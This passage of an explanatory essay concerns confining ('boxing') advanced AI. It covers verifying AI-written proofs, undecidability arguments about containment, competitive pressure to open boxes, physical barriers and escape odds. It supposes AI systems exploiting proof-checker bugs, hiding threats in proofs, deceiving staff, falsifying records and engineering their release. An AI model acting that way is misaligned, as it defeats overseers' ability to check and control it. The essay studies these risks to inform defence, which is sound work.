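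*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo that covered all 175,187 files and found that the results rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. On November 25, Anthropic staff and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, and six checkers accepted that too, in a run of about five hours.

These people did not have to trust Claude, or even understand the proof. The formal proof is complete, but Rubinstein's own guide for human readers is not. The guide, a 265-page draft written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Claude was not in a box, but the same checks would work on a proof from a boxed system. So at least one kind of valuable answer, which people had failed to find for more than 150 years, is safe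 to believe whoever wrote it.

### What the checkers did not check

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean, a proof checker, can confirm that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement people intended. It also classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a simple example of a wrong statement. Its two lines of code look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for positive whole numbers, the sum of two cubes is never a cube, and the same holds for every higher power. But the statement in the code is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

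Mismatches also occur in serious work. In October 2026, OpenAI published 290 results with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily assume that it did. One paper claims to settle a question open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries.

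Some statements are also very long. Expressing the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, in Lean takes about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case because its statement is short and people had written it before any AI proved it. The owner of a boxed system could likewise require people to settle the exact question before the system starts on an answer.

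The checkers can have faults too. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports that AI agents are very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs. A system that found such a bug could use it to pass off a false proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) considers this a theoretical worry so far, because he has not seen an AI agent try it without being asked.

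Breitner responded to the bugs with con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem, assuming standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the checker and its proof under his close supervision, and con-leche later accepted Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Checkers from other developers also accepted the Riemann proof, and Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so neither proof depends on Claude's checker alone. An owner who distrusts a boxed system should keep at least one checker that the system had no part in writing.

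Compiling a Lean proof also runs code that could do something besides prove a theorem. The Xena post describes compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, which needed a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores to finish. For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities ran the checkers on an exported file that contains the steps of the proof but no executable code.

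Finally, a valid proof can contain more than its theorem needs. In 2010, Christiano warned that a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis might also encode a threat that tricks people into giving the AI more influence. The two versions of the 2026 proof give an idea of how much room there is for hidden content. The original is more than 200 times as long as the short one, yet both prove the same theorems and the checkers accept both. Nobody has suggested that either version hides anything, but a proof checker would not detect it if one did.

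An owner could deal with this by running the checker inside the box and releasing only its verdict. Mathematicians would then learn that the hypothesis is true but wouldn't see the new ideas in the proof, which are much of the reason they want one.

### Answers that only use can test

A drug is much harder to check than a proof. A chemist can confirm that a sample contains the molecule the system described, but that doesn't show how the molecule will affect a patient over ten years or in combination with other drugs. Trials can reveal some of these effects but may miss rare ones. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that no one in a trial of 3,000 people will have it.

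That figure applies to an accidental side effect. A hostile designer could look for one that appears only after the trial ends. More and longer trials would help, but they would require more outside steps.

| Answer from the system | What people can check without trusting it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a theorem that people stated in advance | That the theorem follows from the axioms | What else the text of the proof may carry |
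| Casting schedule for a foundry | That it stays within the limits and no other is worth more | Whether people entered the right limits and prices |
| Program with a formal specification | That it meets the specification, if a proof comes with it | Anything the specification leaves out |
| Turbine alloy | Composition, and strength in tests | Behaviour after years of service |
| Drug | The molecule, and its effects during trials | Rare, late or combined effects |
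| Advice on strategy | The facts and arguments it cites | Most of the consequences |

Mathematics loses little speed in a box, and its answers are the easiest to check. Work on the alloy or the drug slows down a lot in a box and produces answers that are hard to check.

It is hard to find enough questions whose answers can be checked. *pivotal acts using an unaligned agi* identifies this as the main obstacle to its own scheme, since nobody has a mathematical definition of most of the problems people want solved. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that no intelligence can prove a falsehood, but "this drug is safe" can't be proved as a theorem until someone describes the human body in axioms.

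### The halting problem and the harm problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no program can perfectly decide whether running an AI, or any program the AI wrote, would cause harm. This limits what people can expect from a program they might write to check answers when they cannot check every one themselves.

Their proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can decide this correctly in every case. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that runs the first to predict whether the second will stop, and then does the opposite, which makes the prediction wrong.

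The proof about harm goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a function Harm(*R*, *D*) that always finishes and correctly reports whether running program *R* on input *D* will harm humans. A second function, Control(*R*, *D*), blocks the program if the report is "true" and allows it otherwise.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm(*T*, *I*), that first runs *T* on *I* and then runs HarmHumans(), a procedure that harms people and takes a finite time.
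3. *T* runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone by itself. HaltHarm gets as far as HarmHumans() only if *T* stops. It therefore harms people if *T* halts on *I*, and otherwise does not.
4. Use Harm to judge HaltHarm. Its verdict reveals whether *T* halts on *I*. Since *T* and *I* could be any program and input, Harm would solve the halting problem.
5. No program can solve the halting problem, so Harm cannot exist.

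Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program on any input and can perform at least one operation that harms humans. Judging whether the machine is harmful would then require judging every possible program. They conclude that containment is "incomputable", meaning that no single algorithm solves every case.

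Most of this argument also applies to properties other than harm. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved the same result for every property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have it and others do not. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which also constructs a program that first runs an arbitrary program and shows the behaviour in question only if that program stops.

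The Max Planck Society's press release about the 2021 paper was headlined *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, a much stronger claim than the theorem supports.

### Room for a cautious judge

Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that the theorem concerns a judge that must handle every program, whereas engineers need to know about particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this objection by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program, but CSER replies that designers could build an AI without that ability.

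Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose something similar in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, with AI architectures that are guaranteed to halt. This guarantee is not enough for safety, because HarmHumans() halts too. But if the number of steps has a known limit, the trick in the proof fails, because a judge can run *T* for that many steps in isolation and see whether it stops. The deadlines discussed earlier would set such a limit.

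A judge can also make mistakes and still prevent all harm, provided it only errs by blocking harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as a strategy that stops the machine when it would do harm "and allows it otherwise". Their proof depends on both parts of that definition. A judge that blocks everything meets the first part but fails the second. A less extreme judge could block every program that contains HarmHumans() anywhere in its code. It would wrongly block HaltHarm whenever *T* runs forever, but if HarmHumans() were the only harmful procedure, it would never allow a harmful program.

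Programmers already use judges like this. Many programming languages come with a checker that rejects any program it cannot show to be free of certain errors, including some that would have run without trouble. The owner of a boxed system would lose some good answers in the same way, and the theorem does not help to estimate how many.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods exist, but conclude that their error rate can at best be "arbitrarily small, yet positive". Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, grants that people can fully verify a simple program that plays noughts and crosses, but argues that partial safety amounts to none when human survival is at stake. But an owner choosing among imperfect precautions needs to know how large each error rate is, because a one-in-a-billion risk is very different from a one-in-ten risk. A judge can also, in principle,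 make all its errors on the side of caution.

Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver as an example. It is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no general method can identify it. When they wrote, the best known program with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others were unresolved. In 2024, an online collaboration gave a computer-checked proof that this program holds the record. The general problem remains unsolvable, but the collaboration settled this case by working through particular programs. Similar work is unlikely to get much further, because six-state programs can run for so long that nobody could write out the number of steps.

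Unlike any judge, a wall doesn't have to predict anything, because it stops harmless and harmful things alike. The proof depends on such a wall, since its third step assumes that *T* can do no harm while it runs in isolation. Despite its title, the paper therefore takes perfect isolation for granted, and its result concerns deciding what to let out. How well real walls isolate a real computer is a matter for physics and engineering.

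The proof also assumes that the judge has an exact definition of harm, which nobody has. In practice, the lack of a definition and the complexity of AI systems are probably both greater obstacles than undecidability. CSER concedes that an AI system could be too complicated to predict even if no theorem ruled out prediction.

An owner can avoid part of the problem by judging answers instead of the system that produces them. The programs that checked the Riemann proof only had to go through a finite text to its end, without predicting what Claude would do. If the answer is a program, the owner can demand a proof that it stays within a stated limit and refuse to run it without one. The system does the hard work of finding the proof, which the owner can then check easily. Some harmless programs will never get a proof, so the owner has to do without them. People still have to state the limit,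 which is fairly simple for a program that must keep a furnace below a certain temperature but much harder for one that trades on financial markets.

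## The competitive cost of keeping a system boxed

An owner who refuses every program that lacks a proof, and has staff screen all the other answers, gives up part of what the system could do and is at a disadvantage against a rival who skips both precautions. If the rival pulls far enough ahead, competitive pressure could force the owner to open the box, even if no one has breached it.

### From a worse product to an open box

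The argument that competition will defeat boxing has five steps:

1. Confinement makes a system worse at some tasks.
2. Those tasks are worth a lot, either to customers or to the owner's own research.
3. At least one rival has a comparable system and does not confine it.
4. The rival's gains arrive before any harm does, and the rival can spend them on a better system.
5. The careful owner has to open the box or fall behind.

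Vinge's remark that competition would favour machines without built-in rules is an early version of this argument, but it only partly applies to boxes. A built-in rule covers everything the machine does, whereas a box barely hinders work that needs no outside contact, such as proving theorems. On other work, a box can be a greater disadvantage than a rule. For example, a company can install a rule-bound assistant in a customer's email, but the owner of a boxed system can sell only its answers.

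Armstrong and Bostrom, who wrote about oracles with Sandberg in 2012, modelled a race between AI developers with Carl Shulman a year later. Each team in the model has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of

skill − safety

wins the race. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − safety.

Suppose one team has a skill of 0.8 and the other 0.5. If the weaker team takes no precautions, it scores 0.5, and the stronger team can choose a safety level of just under 0.3 and still win. To win, the leader must therefore keep its safety level below its lead in skill. Here that leaves about a 70% chance of disaster, even though the more careful team won.

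Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and greater hostility between them raise the danger. More surprisingly, so does better knowledge of how capable each team is. A team that knows it is only slightly ahead knows exactly how many precautions it must drop to stay ahead. The model is crude, since it has a single race with a single winner and treats all precautions alike. But it gives a useful rule for boxing. An owner can keep a system boxed as long as boxing sets the owner back by less than its lead over rivals.

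### When the gatekeeper becomes the slowest part

Gwern argues that human checks become a greater competitive disadvantage as machines improve. A footnote to *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* considers people who work with tool AIs, specialized programs that leave the decisions to their users. As the tools get faster, the human share of the working time approaches 100%. Once a general AI is even slightly better than a person at using the tools, competition favours replacing the person.

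A gatekeeper is in much the same position as Gwern's tool user. Suppose a job takes six hours of machine work and one hour of human checking. A rival who skips the check finishes in six hours instead of seven. If the machine becomes 100 times faster, the job takes about 64 minutes with the check and less than four without it. The rival is now almost 18 times as fast, although the gatekeeper works at the same speed as before.

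Nick Szabo, a computer scientist whom Gwern quotes, doubts that general AI would be profitable. He expects specialized machines to "soundly beat" it in the marketplace, which would leave little commercial reason to build a system that needs a box. Gwern replies that somebody still has to choose and direct those machines, and that this job is a large market for general AI.

The calculation also assumes that the check adds only delay, but in 2026 human judgement still improved the work a good deal. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers criticized their agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that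 the human edge in ideas would last. A company that dismissed its reviewers now would work faster but produce worse results, though this may not be true for long.

### What developers connect and what they keep offline

On the If Anyone Builds It page about whether developers can keep an AI in a box, Yudkowsky and Soares answer, "They won't." An AI that can read email and browse the web earns more than one that can't, and they note that Microsoft and Apple already build such assistants into their products. They add that if one company confined its AI too tightly to act, a more reckless developer's AI would control the future. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, also from If Anyone Builds It, they write that developers try to make their systems act more independently because users want it.

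They are clearly right about commercial products. But developers also use agents in their own research, where the gains could compound. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization ran 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. By October, according to The Rundown AI, the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day.

Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values the agents' work at list prices. OpenAI's own figures are consistent with that doubling rate, since the median researcher's daily use rose from about $600 in mid-August to roughly four times that in October. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

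Anthropic relies on agents just as heavily. The Decoder reports that Claude writes over 90% of the company's code. Anthropic estimates, partly from Claude's own ratings, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. At that rate, a competitor that got no help from AI could fall behind by as much as 11 months of ordinary progress every year. However, METR's assessment was not a controlled experiment, and progress on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to research with vaguer goals.

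A competitor with a boxed system would still get some of that help, because most AI research can be done inside a large enough box. None of these figures separates the value of the agents from the value of connecting them to the outside world, so they show why a developer would want agents in its research but are weak evidence that it needs to put them online.

Training is the main exception to the trend towards connection. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that AIs have no internet access during training, but object that the computers they run on are usually online. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, calls for sandboxed environments during research, then testing and close monitoring once staff start using a model. 日本時事新聞's article on the same policy, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that OpenAI trains its models in environments with no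 internet connection.

OpenAI thus confines a system at one stage and connects it at the next. The competition argument explains why OpenAI connects the system, because customers pay for the connected product. It does not explain why OpenAI pays for some isolation first, despite having strong competitors.

### A week of tighter isolation at OpenAI

Few developers have published figures on how isolation affects their work, but OpenAI has released some from the summer of 2026. On August 7, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company required staff to run Astra only in more secure research environments. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

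Those percentages imply that the other models were already using about three times as much computing power as Astra, and that total use fell by only about 2%, so the new restrictions left very little hardware idle. But researchers quickly moved their work from the restricted model to less restricted ones, as Vinge would have predicted. They did so within a single company, without pressure from a rival's product.

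The figures cover only one week, and computing time is a poor measure of scientific progress. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the higher security standards required substantial engineering work and caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research". Despite the delays, OpenAI stayed near the front, with GPT-6.2 Astra among the strongest public models by November. The secure environments were much less restrictive than a box with a gatekeeper, which would presumably have caused greater costs and delays.

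### Where people put up with isolation

Some fields have kept up expensive isolation for decades. Scientists who study Ebola work in sealed suits with their own air supply, in laboratories that filter the air and sterilize the waste, and getting in and out takes part of every working day. Governments run classified networks with no connection to the internet, and their staff accept slow file transfers and a smaller choice of software. In 2024, Microsoft set up a version of GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on such a network.

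Ebola laboratories and intelligence agencies have incentives to isolate their work that AI companies mostly lack. A leak from an Ebola laboratory would probably infect its own staff first, and other laboratories that handle the virus have to follow similar rules. An intelligence agency would lose its own secrets, so it is willing to pay for a separate network. When an AI company boxes a system, much of the protection goes to people who will never be its customers, and its customers get a less convenient product.

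A boxed system can also be worth owning even if it doesn't match an unboxed one. In the earlier example, the boxed system finished the mathematical project 44 times faster than a human team, so an owner whose competitors have only human teams could easily tolerate the delay for screening.

People would pay to use even Gwern's sealed room, where a year passes during one day outside, when an early answer is worth a great deal. Gwern suggests that a hedge fund could send in analysts with a copy of the data they need and beat its competitors to a discovery, and that companies might bid for every available day. Pure mathematicians could work there too, but Gwern doubts they are in enough of a hurry to justify the price. Financial research may therefore be a better business for a boxed system than mathematics, even though its answers are much harder to check.

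An owner with several systems could keep its newest one boxed for research and pay for it by selling access to an older, connected one. This works until a rival starts selling a system as good as the boxed one.

The five steps establish that developers face strong pressure not to keep a system boxed. This pressure is strongest for a company that sells general-purpose assistants and has a competitor a few months behind. The steps do not prove that nobody can keep a system boxed, because they do not hold when the owner has a long lead or the customer asks for isolation.

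### Rules that bind every competitor

The competitive pressure against boxing a system depends on a rival leaving a comparable system unconfined. If the law required every developer to box its most capable systems, none could win customers by leaving its own open. Vinge thought such laws would fail. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

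His objection is strong against a rule that one country adopts alone, but weaker against an international rule for systems that need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. Inspectors would still find isolation harder to verify than a limit on computing power. They can estimate a data centre's size from its buildings and electricity supply, but they would need access to the computers to learn which programs can reach the internet.

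Some developers have asked for common restraints. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and also wanted mandatory safety rules. According to The Decoder, Anthropic wants the world to have a verifiable way to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends that governments require developers to secure the systems they control, and that leading companies act together while governments change the companies' incentives. A company has good reason to ask for such rules if it wants to be more careful but fears losing ground, or if it is large and expects the rules to burden its smaller competitors more.

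The main American initiatives of 2026 focus on measures other than isolation. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed, under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, each of which would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and mandatory boxing is not among their headline measures. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls, due by January 31, 2027, could still include some form of isolation.

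## What physical isolation protects against

A law requiring isolation would have to specify which barriers a developer must put up. Plans for a box usually include five barriers, and each depends on different people.

| Barrier | What it stops | What it assumes | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network connection | Sending data over the internet, and copying itself to other machines | Nobody adds a connection later, and staff check what they carry in and out | Network engineers, and everybody who works near the machine |
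| No robotic parts | Direct action on objects, such as opening a valve | Staff do not open the valve on the system's advice | Whoever approves new equipment |
| Shielding | Radio signals in both directions | The metal has no gaps, even at the door and around cables | A specialist who tests it regularly |
| Sealed room | Theft, and uninvited visitors with their devices | People with keys follow the rules | Guards, and whoever issues the keys |
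| Power that can be cut | All further computing on that machine | Somebody notices trouble in time and can reach every source of power | An operator on duty with the authority to act |

### Keeping the barriers up

An inspector can confirm that a computer has no network connection only at the moment of the inspection. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) distinguishes the connections that exist at one instant, of which an air-gapped machine has none, from all the routes by which storage media ever cross the gap. It blames a recorded breach of an air gap on a defender who had relied on the absence of current connections. Because staff carry the media, the owner can have them cross the gap less often. But staff can also undo the gap by accident. *The AGI Containment Problem* warns that developers may create connections to get around technical problems, and the temptation grows as isolation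 becomes more inconvenient.

Leaving out robotic parts takes much less upkeep. Chalmers worried that AI systems with bodies would compete with people for space and energy and could hurt people directly. A computer without arms can hurt people only through somebody like Alice, who builds what it designs.

Shielding technology exists, but *The AGI Containment Problem* notes that its users are mostly armed forces, so an ordinary AI company would have to hire people who know how to install and test it.

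The room has to protect the system from people as well as contain it. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, expect that a working prototype will attract spies and that an employee might release it for ideological reasons. Locks work much better against spies than against such an employee. But few people need to go near a boxed system, so its owner can screen and train them more carefully than a large company can screen its whole workforce.

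Someone who owns the machine and is standing next to it can easily cut the power. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Vermeer told Hall that a local cutoff was "probably technically trivial", though he thought a global one almost impossible. Outsiders have a harder time. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that American officials could not lawfully cut the power to an escaped system quickly enough. They rank disconnection from the grid last of six responses because it is the least precise and the most costly.

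Cutting the grid connection may not even stop the computers. Colgan and colleagues describe two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports on 12 projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, whose main power supply is on site. When the gas turbines at an off-grid data centre in Virginia failed for 24 hours that July, diesel generators took over. The owner of a box should therefore put the switch between the machine and every power supply, including batteries.

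Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that the switch could work in reverse, with each chip stopping unless it received an approved message every minute. A lost message would then halt the system. Nobody would need to reach a plug in an emergency, but the message would be one more channel into the box, and somebody would still have to decide when to stop sending it. Vermeer doubts that owners would choose to stop it, since a shutdown would cost them money and help their competitors.

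A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress arrives. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that nobody has made clear who would trigger such a switch, what it would turn off, or when that would be justified.

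### Simple barriers and clever ones

In their 2012 paper on oracles, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom treated physical security as the easy part of the problem. People have centuries of practice at keeping things inside buildings, and a computer with no moving parts can't physically force its way out. The system's answers and the people who read them are much harder to secure.

They also considered simple, inert barriers safer than clever ones. A concrete wall runs no program, so even a superintelligence could not reprogram it. An electronic lock, or a second AI that watches the first, runs code, and code has mistakes. Babcock and colleagues searched a public list of known security flaws and found that every major sandboxing and virtual-machine product they checked had had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years. They saw no reason to expect that any of these products would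 ever hold a system smarter than people. In 2026, AI agents well short of that level got past software isolation.

Software can be made almost as predictable as a physical barrier, however. *Containment Verification* (2026) proposes a layer of code that lets an AI choose only from a short, fixed list of actions, and a mathematical proof that nothing else can get through. The guarantee "does not weaken with model capability", because a more capable system still has the same list to choose from. It fails if the running code differs from the code in the proof, or if the proof leaves out something that matters. It also provides very little protection if the list lets the AI run any command it chooses. It does not cover persuasion, since a sentence that misleads the gatekeeper is a permitted output.

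*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) compares a simulated superintelligent agent with one that acts more or less at random. In the hardest digital task, the superintelligent agent had a 77-fold advantage, which fell to 18-fold when the researchers added chokepoints that every agent had to pass. In a physical task, chokepoints cut the advantage from 82-fold to 43-fold. The superintelligent agent stayed far ahead in both. The simulated chokepoints were programmed to hold, so these figures show how much a working barrier would help, but not whether a real barrier would work.

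### What has to cross the boundary

A box is useful only if people and data cross its boundary. Chalmers used the term "leakproof singularity" for the ideal of a simulated world from which nothing escapes, and concluded that it is impossible, or at least pointless. An AI with no effect on people would be as useless as the one buried in concrete, and even watching an AI lets information out.

Chalmers's argument goes further than the one about Alice, who gets into trouble by following instructions, because his observers need not follow any. A superintelligence that had read enough human writing could work out what behaviour would make its observers release it, and behave that way without ever addressing them. So he wanted to stop information from leaking in as well, including hints that somebody had designed the simulated world. Even then, he thought a superintelligence that wanted to get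 out would almost certainly succeed.

A perfectly isolated system can't be useful, but not every leak is necessarily big enough to matter, and an owner can make the authorized ones very small. Chalmers stood by his proposal of simulated worlds. He thought early systems might stay confined long enough for people to study them, and that this was safer than giving them bodies.

Covert channels in the hardware add leaks that nobody intended.

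### One error, one copy

Every crossing is a chance for somebody to make a mistake. Suppose that staff let something dangerous through once in 1,000 exchanges. The chance of at least one failure in *n* exchanges is

1 − 0.999^*n*

which comes to about 5% for the laboratory project discussed earlier, with its 50 exchanges. An owner who ran 640 such projects side by side would have 32,000 exchanges and should expect about 32 failures.

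Babcock and colleagues fear that a dangerous system that escapes even once could do immense damage before anyone had a second chance to contain it. Yampolskiy similarly distinguishes easier versions of the control problem, which people can attempt repeatedly, from the worst case, which they can attempt only once. *The AGI Containment Problem* therefore recommends layers of different kinds, with alarms that go off when a system gets through one layer and before it reaches the next.

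Layers of protection help most when they fail for unrelated reasons. Colgan and colleagues list four reasons the people who could stop an AI system might fail to do so: they are unwilling, they are unable, the system has taken over their tools, or they cannot agree in time. If these failures were independent, all four would be very unlikely to happen at once. But a capable system could deliberately cause them by deceiving the staff or falsifying the records they rely on.

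Boxing a system also provides less evidence about it than its owner might hope. The case for boxing assumes that good behaviour under observation proves little, and this is still true behind an air gap. *The AGI Containment Problem* lists six requirements for a container, including trustworthy logs, reliable alarms and hardware that staff can restore to a clean state after each test. Removing the network connection helps with only one of the six, closing unintended channels. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) likewise treats isolation as one claim, and anything else a developer might want to know about a system as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

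Years of good behaviour in isolation are weak evidence of how an AI system would behave with access to money, customers or other computers, because it has had no opportunity to misuse such access.

Finally, a box confines only the copy inside it. It does nothing about copies run from stolen weights, or from weights the developer has already licensed to another firm. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, and Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites that could run an escaped system are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to see than those that could have produced it.

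Other developers can also build their own AI systems. Research by RAND on protecting the ideas behind AI progress finds that they are much harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Yampolskiy notes that the control problem, in its usual global form, covers every advanced AI system, because a single uncontrolled one could be the threat. Isolating one computer does not solve that problem. This is a fair objection to treating boxing as a complete answer, but it applies equally to giving one system good goals.

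### Limits that no intelligence removes

Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesized the opposite in 2025, that people can build useful safeguards even against a superintelligence. It would still have to obey the limits of computation, information and physics, and engineers could base safeguards on those limits. They want barriers that deny, delay and expose a hostile system's actions, though they do not expect perfect containment. Security engineers already think about human attackers this way.

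*Boxing an AI System* gives the example of two people who exchange a secret message while an AI tries to read it. As the AI becomes more capable, the two people move their keys offline, shield their equipment, and switch to codes that should withstand quantum computers. Against an AI that can invent new physics, they fall back on the one-time pad, a code from the age of the telegraph.

A one-time pad adds a random letter to each letter of the message. Number the letters from 0 to 25, and let *m* be a letter of the message and *k* the random letter in the same position of the key. The coded letter is

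*c* = (*m* + *k*) mod 26

where "mod 26" means going back to the start of the alphabet after Z. For any coded text of ten letters, there is a key that turns it into each of the 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, possible ten-letter messages. An attacker who tried every key would end up with all of those messages and no clue to which was the real one. Greater intelligence cannot help, because the coded text contains nothing about the message except its length. The key must be random, secret, as long as the message, and never used again.

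The delay and exposure can be put into numbers too. Suppose that each escape attempt succeeds with probability *s*, leads to detection and shutdown with probability *d*, and otherwise leaves the system free to try again. The chance that it eventually gets out is

*s* / (*s* + *d*)

With *s* at 1% and no detection, the system will eventually escape. If *d* is 9%, the chance that it ever escapes falls to one in ten, even though the physical confinement is no stronger. This assumes that the owner shuts the system down after detecting an attempt, and that the system doesn't wait until it finds an attempt it is nearly sure will succeed. Waiting would raise *s* and lower *d*.

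Human attackers have already beaten several of the barriers on RAND's list. The malware Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010, although the plant's control systems were not on the internet. Spies have long got past encryption and shielded rooms by deceiving or recruiting people with access. Critics of the hypothesis reasonably doubt that a superintelligence would find such barriers harder than people did. They add that engineers need years to test and strengthen defences, and might not have that long if AI improved very quickly.

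The objection is strong against an air gap or a shielded room on its own, and weaker against the limits themselves. One-time pads are mathematically sound, but the makers of the Soviet pads printed some of the key pages twice, which allowed American codebreakers to read all or part of about 3,000 messages from the 1940s. This supports Vermeer and Heitzenrater on what is possible in principle, and their critics on what to expect from an ordinary organisation under pressure.

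Their approach has an advantage over a box because the same barriers can surround a power station or a laboratory that stores dangerous viruses, where they would work against any developer's AI, including a stolen copy. But there are many such places to protect, and one box is far easier to inspect. RAND's own *Planning and Preparedness* asks what practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligent system.

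### A system that knows nothing about people

An owner can also make a box stronger by controlling what the system learns. In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described "STEM AI", a model trained only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Without data about people, it would have little basis for deceiving them. David Dalrymple, another researcher, suggested a stricter rule, under which the system would receive only data that would be just as likely if octopus-like creatures had built it in a universe with different physics.

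Defenders of this approach argue that a system that knows nothing about its situation is much easier to box, and that withholding this information need not slow it down. Babcock and colleagues add that it is easier to keep secrets from a boxed AI than from an ordinary attacker, because researchers choose everything it learns from. The material to withhold includes personal details about staff, books on psychology and salesmanship, and manuals for the machine it runs on. A more capable system might still infer facts about people from novels, or about its surroundings from physics.

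They describe three levels of effort:

- **Light:** staff avoid loading sensitive material and use a filter to catch what they miss.
- **Medium:** the system deals only with a simulated environment that has as few clues as possible about the world outside.
- **Heavy:** somebody proves that a complete description of the simulated world would not be enough to deduce anything important about the real one.

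Babcock and colleagues doubt that anyone could produce the proof. They also expect developers in a race to reject any heavy measures, but think responsible ones might accept measures that keep costs within the same order of magnitude.

The usual reply is that such a system is less useful. It may think as fast as any other, but there are many jobs it cannot do at all. Advising on an election, for example, requires an understanding of people. Even an engineering job such as designing a faster chip requires knowledge of existing factories, suppliers and software, and most of that information reveals something about the people who produced it. The system can also infer a lot about what people can already do from the problems they ask it to solve.

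Withholding information about human psychology is harder with today's language models, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Deleting every page about psychology would still leave a model with millions of examples of people arguing, apologising and changing their minds. Withholding data also makes it harder to teach an AI what people value, because this requires the same information that would help it manipulate them.

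This barrier, like the rest of the box, therefore interferes least with work in mathematics. The turbine alloy is an intermediate case. The system needs data about metals and furnaces, but the owner can leave out the names of the foundry's staff and the building's layout.

### What "reliable" would require

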